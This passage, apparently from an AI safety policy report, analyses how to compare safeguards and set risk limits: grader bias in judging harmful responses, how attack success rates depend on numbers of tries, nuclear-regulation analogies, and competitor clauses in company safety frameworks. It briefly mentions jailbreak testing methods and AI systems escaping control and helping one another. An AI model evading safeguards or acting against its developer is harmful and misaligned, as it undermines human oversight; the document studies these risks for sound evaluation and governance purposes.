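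Wang (2025) refined the method in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* by separating chance error due to the choice of questions from error due to a model answering the same question differently each time. Pairing reduces the first, and averaging several answers to each question reduces the second. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either technique alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, variation in the answers was usually the larger source of error once the questions were paired. A developer who runs each request only once may therefore miss much of the benefit of pairing.

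Developers often have more than two candidates. Six equally good filters make 15 pairs, and at the usual 5% level there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one pair will appear to differ. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Evan Miller's method to any number of models and concludes that claims about their order need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

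An analyst also has to decide which requests the claim is about. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. If the filters in the example always treat a request the same way, filter 2 is certainly better on the 200 requests tested. The interval of 2.5 to 11.5 points applies to other requests of the same kind.

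### When a shared grader preserves the ranking

Someone has to decide whether each response is harmful. Because there can be thousands of them, developers often use another language model as the grader. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the effect of its mistakes. If h is the true share of harmful responses, t is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

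measured rate = t × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose a grader catches a fraction t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones. If t and f are the same for both systems, the measured difference between their rates of harmful responses is (t − f) times the true difference. The order is therefore correct whenever t is greater than f, but the grader understates the difference unless it makes no errors. For example, if the true rates are 20% and 10%, a grader with t = 90% and f = 10% will report 26% and 18%. The second system's rate then appears to be about 70% of the first's, when it is really half.

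The ranking of two systems can be wrong if the grader's error rates differ between them, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems both give harmful responses half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates of harmful responses are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the grader correctly flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. The paper also mentions a real case in which two graders often mistook one model's way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this error with other models. Testing the systems on more requests would not remove such a bias.

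Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two graders ranked a pair of models in the wrong order on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but both graders put it about 12 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The value of t − f, calculated for correct answers instead of harmful ones, was much lower for the more accurate model (0.09 against 0.38 with one grader, and 0.18 against 0.53 with the other).

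*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the true rate as (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f). But when Fiedler used the same t and f for both models, this correction made the better model appear 22 to 33 points worse than the other. A different correction, which used human-labelled answers from each model separately, ranked the models correctly but made the gap about three times too large. Fiedler advises developers to measure t − f for each model, report how much it differs, and, if it differs a lot, weaken their claims instead of looking for a more favourable correction.

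Safety graders have similar faults. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila, compared four graders with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on which model had produced the response and how the tester had attacked it. In one case, the attack method with the highest success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. However, people labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged. This left out most of the easy harmless responses, so the four graders are probably more accurate in ordinary use. It also means that nobody checked how many harmful responses the other grader had missed.

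Changing the grader seems to change the ranking more often with some graders than with others. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five graders compare nine AI systems, then checked the results against human votes on which answer people preferred, not which was safer. The rank correlation with the human order, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Graders may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than the other graders did. By contrast, comparisons between models on *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, stayed much the same whichever grader was used.

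It is easy to repeat a comparison with a second grader, but agreement between the two is limited evidence that the result is right. In Han and Kim's study, conclusions shared by two graders from different companies were right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single grader. The whole gain came from filtering out one poor grader's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on some types of request.

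Some disagreement between graders cancels out when two systems are compared. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three graders scored 141 responses from four models on a safety test. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. A grader that is equally strict with both systems moves their scores in the same direction, so most of the 44% should cancel out in a comparison. The 17% cancels out only if the graders disagree no more about one system's responses than about the other's. Messing also warns that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology. This warning applies fully to a single score but may overstate the problem for a difference between two scores.

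### Comparing attack success rates across studies

A developer comparing two filters can test both on the same requests with the same grader, which someone comparing published attack success rates usually cannot do. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, found no clear standard for measuring the rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable graders sometimes make a fair comparison impossible.

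The requests used in a test may not be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published set of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers most of them gets a high attack success rate without doing anything very dangerous, so its score is little help in comparing it with a model tested on requests that more clearly break the rules.

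Studies also count tries differently. In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each request, and an automated scorer picked the most promising response, while the older method was judged on a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed 98% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that 83% of unmodified requests succeeded at least once when each was tried 50 times. The best of 17 specialised methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

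The number of tries per request can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose that system X always fails on a fifth of harmful requests and never on the rest, while system Y has an independent 2% chance of failing on each try at any request. With one try per request, X fails on 20% of requests and Y on 2%. With 100 tries, X still fails on 20%, but Y fails on 87%. Y is therefore safer against people who give up after one refusal, but X is safer against persistent attackers. False alarms also accumulate with more tries. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a system that never gives a harmful response will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 tries at each.

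A safeguard's ranking can also depend on how a study defines a harmful response. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Under that definition, making a model's dangerous answers useless does not improve a safeguard's score. A study that counted only accurate and usable answers as harmful might rank the same safeguard first.

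An alternative is to measure how much work an attack takes. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK agency found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. However, for two systems released six months apart, defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on one as on the other. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well, so comparing success rates would not have revealed the difference.

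### From a ranking on a test to a ranking of risk

Even a perfect comparison of how often two filters fail a test doesn't measure the harm those failures would cause. Filter 2 missed four requests that filter 1 blocked, and filter 1 missed 18 that filter 2 blocked. If real attackers make all these requests equally often, filter 2 allows more harm than filter 1 when each of the four does more than 4.5 times as much damage as each of the 18. That is plausible if the four concern biological weapons and the 18 concern petty fraud. The developer can therefore learn more by reading those 22 requests than by adding another hundred to the test.

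*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve people's exposure to harm, because researchers have seldom compared such scores with what happens in use. Two models with the same average score across several tests can behave very differently on one type of request, so a ranking by average score cannot show which is safer in any particular respect, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes. The choice of test also matters, since *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the same models ranked differently on different tests of AI agents.

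OpenAI has checked whether tests rank models correctly by how they behave in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. They compared the new model's rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these responses with its rate after release. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, made up of difficult prompts on which models had previously misbehaved, did so only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

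This is strong evidence that, for predicting everyday behaviour, a representative sample of requests matters more than a difficult one. But the method also made large errors, such as predicting 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations when the actual figure was 35.2. Automated graders measured the rates both before and after release, so any errors they made both times would not show up in the comparison. Ordinary conversations also don't show how well a safeguard works against the few users determined to defeat it.

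A developer could compare safeguards against such users by randomly assigning accounts to two filters and counting confirmed misuse under each. Investigators would need to search equally hard in both groups, without relying on the filters' own alerts, or the filter that detects more misuse would appear to allow more. They would also have to track banned users who return under new accounts. For harms too rare to count, the developer could run a randomised trial like the one with laboratory novices, giving each group a model with a different filter and measuring how far people get. The novice trial had too few successes to measure a ratio precisely, so comparing two good filters would require far more people or an easier task.

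Where neither is practical, experts can estimate the link. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked specialists to translate scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench into probabilities in a model of cyber risk. For filters, experts could similarly estimate how much an attacker's chance of success falls when the miss rate drops from 20% to 13%. The answer would again be a forecast, but the experts could start from a measured difference between the filters.

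## Decisions that need the absolute level

To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs to know the absolute level of harm that would remain. Comparing safeguards does not provide that, though it can be enough for choosing between them. If two safeguards cost the same, the developer needs to know only which one prevents more harm. If one costs more, the developer also needs to know how much more harm it prevents.

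In the attacker example, suppose that safeguard B (the filter) costs $8 million a year more than safeguard A (the identity check), and that the developer has decided not to release any model it expects to cause more than $15 million of harm a year. The developer does not know whether there are 200 attackers or 2,000.

| Question | With 200 attackers | With 2,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard leaves less harm? | B | B |
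| Is B worth $8 million a year more than A? | No, it prevents only $5 million more | Yes, it prevents $50 million more |
| Is the model safe enough to release with B? | Yes, $5 million of harm remains | No, $50 million of harm remains |

The tenfold increase in attackers leaves the first answer unchanged and reverses the other two.

A developer needs to know the absolute level of risk to decide how much to spend on safety. Once the budget is fixed, the developer can rank safeguards by the harm they prevent per dollar, and an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change that ranking.

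### Break-even levels

The developer may only need to know whether the number of attackers exceeds a certain value. If H is the harm without safeguards, A leaves H/2 and B leaves H/4, so B prevents H/4 more than A. The extra $8 million for B is worth paying when H/4 is above $8 million, so when H is above $32 million. If the other inputs are right, that corresponds to 320 attackers. This break-even level is a switch point for the decision, not for the ranking.

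Suppose the evidence puts H anywhere between $2 million and $200 million. If B cost $400,000 a year more than A, the break-even level would be $1.6 million, which is below the range, so the developer could buy B without refining the estimate. If B cost $60 million more, the break-even level would be $240 million, which is above the range, so the developer could reject B without refining the estimate either. If B cost $8 million more, the break-even level would fall inside the range, and the developer would need better evidence or have to weigh the possibilities.

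Anyone trying to minimise the expected total cost should choose between A and B using the average of H, even if H is more likely to fall on one side of the break-even level. Suppose that H has a lognormal distribution with a median of $20 million and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The chance that H exceeds the break-even level of $32 million is then 42%, so B is more likely than not to cost more than it saves. But rare, very high values raise the average of H to about $280 million. On average B prevents about $70 million more harm than A, almost nine times its extra cost, so B has the lower expected total cost.

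That conclusion depends heavily on the top of the distribution, where there is usually the least evidence. If the analyst rules out values above $200 million, the average falls to about $32 million, almost exactly the break-even level. Reporting only the median and the ranking would hide the assumption about high values that the purchase decision depends on.

The release decision also has break-even levels. Harm stays within the $15 million limit for up to 300 attackers with the identity check and up to 600 with the filter. Between 300 and 600 attackers, the developer can release the model only with the filter. Above 600, neither safeguard keeps harm within the limit.

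### The US rule for changes to nuclear plants

The NRC's guidance on plant changes, first issued in 1998, combines a limit on a difference with a limit on a level. The current revision is Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It applies when a plant's owner wants to change a condition of the plant's licence, such as how often staff test a valve. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents that damage the reactor core in each year of operation. Frequencies in the table are per million reactor-years, so 1 means 10⁻⁶ a year.

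| Increase in core damage frequency | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | The change passes this test |
| Below 1 | The NRC considers the change even if nobody has calculated the total |
| 1 to 10 | It considers the change only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| Above 10 | It does not normally consider the change |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers large releases of radioactivity that happen before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A change has to meet both sets. The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and also examines safety margins and backup protections, so it does not decide based on the calculation alone.

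A uniform error can change which row of the table applies. Suppose an owner calculates an increase of 0.5 and a total of 30. If the true frequencies are all ten times higher, the increase is 5 and the total is 300. The increase is still the same small fraction of the total, but it now fails the test, whereas the NRC would consider an increase of 0.5 without a calculated total.

In an earlier draft of the rule by the NRC's staff, a plant whose total was above 100 per million reactor-years could make only changes that did not increase the risk. *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (Callan, 1997) told the commissioners that this made owners and staff spend effort on changes too small to estimate meaningfully. Minor choices in the calculation could move the result by more than 1 per million reactor-years. The nuclear industry also objected that many plants would exceed 100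 if owners counted every type of accident, which gave owners a reason not to calculate the full total.

The staff therefore proposed to allow very small increases whatever the plant's total. Callan acknowledged that plants already above the guideline could move further above it in small steps. For example, ten changes that each add 0.9 would together add 9, and an owner who proposed that increase as a single change would need to provide evidence about the plant's total. The staff wanted to track the cumulative effect because testing each change against the plant's current state would never detect it. They also wanted owners of plants that appeared to exceed the guideline to explain why they could not make the change in a way that reduced risk.

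A limit on the percentage increase would have been worse. If every plant could raise its risk by 1%, a plant with a total of 500 could add 5, while one with a total of 10 could add only 0.1, so the most dangerous plants could add the most risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the same point about increases in risk caused by AI, observing that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

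The guide also partly supports the view that comparisons are easier. The NRC expects fewer doubts about the model when a decision depends only on the change, because the change usually affects only part of the model. An owner can also design the change to avoid the parts of the plant that the analysis leaves out. But an omission in the affected part can distort the estimated change far more than the total, as Zhu's four-component example showed.

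The NRC is also wary of adding up changes that have opposite effects on risk. A plant owner may propose several changes at once, but should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as ruptured steam generator tubes, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The estimates for these events are based on different evidence, so the actual total risk could rise even if the estimated total stays the same.

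### The case for absolute limits in AI

Some researchers want AI developers to set limits of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents SaferAI's case that each company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily see how much. A stated limit also makes it obvious if the company later weakens its standards.

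The company would use a risk model to turn the limit into pairs of conditions. For example, if an AI model reached a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards would have to block a certain share of attacks. If the safeguards fell short, the company would pause development or deployment. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them.

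SaferAI's position is demanding, given that its own researchers consider their cyber models more useful for relative than for absolute judgments. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discussed how to deal with such uncertainty. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on the discussion and proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, each with its own required safeguards. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

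Those two figures differ by a factor of five, so an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten cannot reliably separate them. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers that grow with the possible error and with the severity of the tier. If the estimate could be ten times too low, a developer would need an estimate below 0.5% to be confident that the true chance was below 5%. The buffer protects the public, but it would also block a system whose risk was correctly estimated at an acceptable 1%. This would give the developer a good reason to pay for better evidence.

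Caputo and colleagues want numbers for only some risks. They consider cybercrime a suitable case because people already report many incidents, and because AI will probably cause minor harms there before major ones. Where the error bars are too large, they would define the tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario in the top tier and partial signs of it in lower ones. They also point out that the public bears the combined risk from all AI companies. This is a strong argument for absolute estimates, because a regulator can add up expected harm across companies but not each company's ranking of its own safeguards.

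Wisakanto and colleagues try to make such totals more complete. In their framework, assessors work through a list of a system's features, including its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can access or control, and a list of the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the features that would make them possible. For each risk, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card, which decision-makers consider alongside other evidence.

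The bands avoid false precision, but they limit which decisions the result can support. Suppose assessors put the chance of an attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and the deaths it would cause between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected number of deaths is then between 1 and 100 a year. This range shows that the risk is below a limit of 200 deaths a year, but not whether it is below a limit of 20. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, lists further weaknesses. Assessors may judge probabilities inconsistently, miss unforeseen risks, or think too little about dangers outside the framework's categories.

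### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI agree that limits on risk are better in principle. Such limits can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can be equally strict about both. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to argue later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But they consider current estimates too unreliable to base release decisions on. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers. A company that may release a model only if the estimated risk is low also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

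One proposal is to use risk estimates before the release decision, when setting capability thresholds. A company would define an acceptable level of risk, use a risk model to work out which AI capabilities would exceed it, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. The risk estimate would be one of several considerations in setting the thresholds. It could also inform a release decision directly. For example, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator if the estimate was too high.

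This has practical advantages, because a capability test is more reliable than a forecast of harm, and the company sets the threshold before it knows how a new model will score. But the level of harm remains uncertain. In the attacker example without safeguards, 200 attackers cause $15 million of harm a year if 1.5% of their attempts succeed, and 2,000 attackers cause the same harm if only 0.15% succeed. The company would therefore have to set its threshold at a much lower capability if there were ten times as many attackers. Misjudging their number would affect every model it tested against that threshold.

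Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied 100,000-fold, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set such limits for AI.

### The debate in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much decisions should depend on risk estimates. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wants testable thresholds based on measurable probabilities and tied to harms. Jackson and colleagues explain that crossing such a threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also measure misuse by expected harm, but they follow Koessler and colleagues in using that measure to inform capability thresholds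 rather than to decide releases.

One cyber example shows when an absolute conclusion can hold despite large uncertainty. It puts the world's annual losses from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it estimates that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year, or about $13 billion if losses without AI are at the bottom of their range. The added harm would therefore exceed the $1 billion benchmark throughout that range.

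If checks on customers reduced exposure to 3% of the public level, restricted access would add about $0.4 billion of harm at the bottom of the range, but $2 billion with the central figure. This fivefold difference in the baseline changes the answer for restricted access but not for public access. The ammonia study resembles the public-access case, because the teams agreed that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit even though their estimates varied a hundredfold.

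The range covers only the uncertainty in the losses without AI. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs for illustration. At the bottom of the range, those inputs would have to overstate the added harm by a factor of 13 to change the conclusion about public access, which is possible because so little evidence supports them. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law, SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total.

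The threshold they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches the threshold's lowest level if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. Two models released in April 2026 had already done so, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to propose a number.

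In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They object that capability tests do not show how large the risk is or whether the safeguards are proportionate to it. They also report that experts disagree on what the best risk modelling is, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds little stable scientific consensus and warns that new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management.

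### Always using the best safeguard available

If nobody can reliably estimate the absolute level of risk, a developer might try to do without an estimate by always using the best safeguard available. That seems to require only a ranking of safeguards. Other industries have a similar rule, under which a risk is acceptable if the operator uses the best available technology.

A rule to choose the best safeguard has to exclude safeguards that cost too much, because the one that leaves the least harm is not to release the model at all. British safety law does this by requiring companies to reduce a risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the attacker example, the filter's extra $8 million is 1.6 times the harm it prevents if there are 200 attackers, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, but 16 times the harm if there are only 20. So the developer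 again needs to know the absolute level of risk, though less exactly.

British nuclear regulators also set limits on either side of this rule. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, an operator can concentrate on whether each further safeguard is worth its cost. Because the limits are a factor of 100 apart, even a rough estimate may show that a plant lies between them. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable even if the operator uses the best safeguard available.

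An upper limit matters even more if the technology is changing. Suppose AI progress doubles the success rate of attacks every year and the filter still blocks three-quarters of otherwise successful attempts. The filter remains the better safeguard, but the harm it fails to prevent rises from $5 million to $10 million after one year and $20 million after two. The developer could not tell from ranking the safeguards that harm had passed the $15 million limit.

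The best available safeguard may also be poor. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched its competitors' strongest commitment on each criterion would score only 54% overall, and 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Because these scores measure written policies, they do not show that the remaining risk is unacceptable, but they suggest that the best current practice falls well short of what SaferAI would expect by the standards of other dangerous industries. Caputo and colleagues add that if attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards, an extremely capable system may be too dangerous to deploy whichever ones the developer chooses.

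The rule works better for safeguards that are worth having at almost any plausible level of risk. Caputo and colleagues suggest that regulators might require strong protection against the theft of a model's parameters regardless of cost.

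## Rules that judge a model's risk against a baseline

A developer can judge a new model by how much it would add to the risk that people already face, rather than by an absolute limit. This added risk, called marginal risk, is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline. The developer accepts the model if the difference is small enough, or if the new model is no riskier than an existing one, so the decision can depend more on the choice of baseline than on the model.

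### One model and four baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), describes several possible baselines. A developer can compare a new model with a world where attackers have no AI, with the AI available at an earlier date such as 2023, with its own previous model, or with a competitor's model.

Suppose a type of cybercrime would cost victims $100 million a year without AI. The models of 2023 raised this to $120 million, the developer's previous model to $138 million, and a rival's recent model to $147 million. Releasing the developer's new model would raise it to $150 million. The developer accepts a marginal risk of up to $15 million a year.

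| Baseline | Harm a year in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| AI models of 2023 | $120 million | $30 million | No |
| Just after the developer's previous model | $138 million | $12 million | Yes |
| Just after the rival's model | $147 million | $3 million | Yes |

Victims lose $150 million a year in every row. The last baseline is right for predicting what this release will change, because the developer cannot undo the harm that other models already cause. The first is right for judging whether AI as a whole has made this crime too costly. A company that uses only the last baseline never has to make that second judgment, and neither do competitors that do the same.

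Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence about their absolute probability, but comparisons can still be meaningful. This is true of ratios, but marginal risk is a difference, so it changes when all the estimates are wrong by the same factor. If every harm figure in the table is ten times too low, the new model adds $30 million to the last baseline instead of $3 million, and it exceeds the $15 million limit in every row.

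A small difference between two large numbers is also hard to measure unless the numbers share most of their error. If the estimates of $147 million and $150 million each have a standard error of 10%, and the errors are independent, the $3 million difference has a standard error of $21 million. A randomised trial like the one with laboratory novices avoids this problem by directly measuring the effect of access to a model, but it covers only part of a pathway and one baseline.

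The choice of baseline also matters for measures of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Suppose research continues at its earlier pace but would have slowed to half that pace without AI tools. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not meet the threshold, which requires a doubling against both baselines. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown gives less reason to expect further acceleration.

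### What company frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is weak for Amazon, which compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search but doesn't mention rivals' models. Microsoft's comparison explicitly includes currently available open-weight models.

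Meta's rule goes further, because a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if an attack would not happen without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either one, so on a literal reading neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the rule in practice.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit competitor clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause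 drew criticism as soon as it appeared in April 2025.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's highest level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for Californian and European rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. This test sounds absolute, but it partly relies on a comparison, because OpenAI judges those levels using capability tiers and defines one of the biological tiers by how much a model helps novices beyond the tools of 2021.

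Anthropic has moved away from holding itself to an absolute standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. At first it allowed an exception because of a rival only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. In October 2024 it loosened this condition, writing that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

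Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. The first group includes keeping its protections against common chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

Anthropic promises to delay its most capable future models, if necessary, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must at least match their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor will soon have such a model, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

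The policy also partly protects against the misuse of marginal risk. Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and say so if it considers that risk significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, approval by two executives is not enough, and the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

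Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that it might adjust its recommended security if a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. In April 2026 it published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists two main changes: new capability levels that trigger assessment before a model reaches a critical level, and a higher security standard for misuse risks. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

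### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The attacker example, where the filter cuts harm from $20 million a year to $5 million, illustrates the companies' argument. If a rival releases an equally capable model without a filter, and everyone the filter stops switches to it, victims lose $20 million a year whether or not the developer keeps its filter, so dropping the filter does no extra harm.

Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged in July 2026 that this had not yet happened. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about the cost of safeguards that their competitors don't use, though no company gives this reason in its framework.

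One difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five developers each offer an equally capable model without a filter. If one of them adds a filter, attackers use the other four models and the harm stays the same, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. Yet if all five added filters, harm would fall by $15 million a year. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every operator liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims.

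The argument also assumes that all the attackers switch. Some may not know which model would help them, and others may find it inconvenient to switch, especially from a closed model to an open-weight one they must run themselves. If a fraction d of the prevented harm reappears through the rival's model, dropping the filter adds 15 × (1 − d) million dollars in harm a year. That is $3 million if d is 80% and $7.5 million if d is 50%. OpenAI would have to decide whether $3 million is a "meaningful" increase, a term it does not define.

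Even if every attacker can switch models, a second unprotected model may help them because they can combine the two. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model gives attackers a 50% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance of completing the second, and the other gives the reverse. With either model alone, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. Using the better model for each step, it succeeds 25% of the time. Williams and colleagues think models probably have such complementary strengths.

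Other harms grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 100 million users and contributes to serious self-harm in one user per million each year, or 100 people. A larger company has 300 million users, and its stronger safeguards keep the rate to one in 10 million, or 30 people. If it weakens its safeguards to the rival's level, its number rises from 30 to 300, and the total for both companies rises from 130 to 400. The rival's lower standard does not reduce this increase, because these users were not looking for the least protected model.

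Williams and colleagues see even less reason to apply the argument to loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, and it could be higher if escaped systems helped one another.

The developer must also establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. If it is 80% sure of each, and the judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. Capability is hard to judge even for a developer's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection. A rival's announcements may exaggerate what its model can do,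 and outsiders may not see safeguards such as account monitoring.

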